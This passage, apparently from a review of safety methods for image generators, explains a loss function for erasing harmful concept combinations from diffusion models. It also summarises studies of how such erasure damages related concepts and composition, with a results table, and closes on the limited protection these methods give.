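L = α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ)).

D measures how far the edited model's noise estimates for a prompt have moved from the original model's, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term shrinks as the response to the combination changes, and the second grows if the responses to the ingredients change. With α = 0.5, L is 1 before any editing. Moving the combination by 3 and the ingredients by a total of 0.1 lowers L to about 0.58. If the ingredients also move by a total of 3, L rises to about 10, so training discourages edits that damage them. The program compares only the early steps of generation, when the broad content of a picture takes shape.

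Nie and colleagues tested the method on pairs of objects, on objects in different painting styles, and on ten harmful themes with 100 combinations each. They report that it removed combinations better than five existing methods, including the one by Kumari and colleagues, while preserving the individual concepts. However, the formula rewards any change in the response to the combination, even if the new picture is still harmful. Nie and colleagues also mainly considered pictures with a single combination, whereas real scenes often contain several.

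Other studies show that it is difficult to keep such edits from affecting other concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and tested them on 5,056 prompts about everyday objects of different colours, sizes and materials. For concepts that the models were supposed to keep, accuracy fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%. It fell most for concepts similar to the erased one. In one example, a model that had lost "red car" drew a white bus when asked for a red one, so removing one combination damaged another that shared a concept with it.

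The damage can extend to composition in general. In *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026), Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues compared 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been altered by different methods to remove nudity. They measured how often each version suppressed nudity on 200 prompts that had produced it before, and how well it could still combine harmless objects, colours and positions. They also rewrote the 200 prompts without nudity and checked how well the pictures matched the new wording. The table shows six of the versions.

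| Erasure method | Nudity suppressed | Change in composition score | Change in match to harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% |
| ADV | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% |

The results of Komaei Koma and colleagues are more mixed than the consistent trade-off they describe between removing a concept and preserving composition. ADV and EraseDiff fit that description, but ACE and ResAlign-u removed nearly all the nudity and kept their average composition scores almost intact. ACE still became 31% worse at placing objects correctly in relation to each other, but gains in other categories offset this loss in its average. ACE and ResAlign-u also did noticeably worse on harmless prompts close to the erased subject, which for a combination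 involving children would include requests for ordinary family photographs.

This study removed a single concept, so it does not test whether a model can lose a combination of concepts but keep the individual ones. It does suggest a simpler option for developers who don't need their model to draw adult nudity. They could erase that concept after training and keep pictures of children in the training data, which would avoid the side effects of filtering them out.

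These methods all give an uncertain amount of protection, for the same reason filters do. If each of the 200 prompts produced one picture, a perfect score shows only that a user probably needs at least 200 attempts. Kumari and colleagues also warn that a different description might still bring the concept back after their method is applied, and that anyone with the model's weights can reintroduce it.
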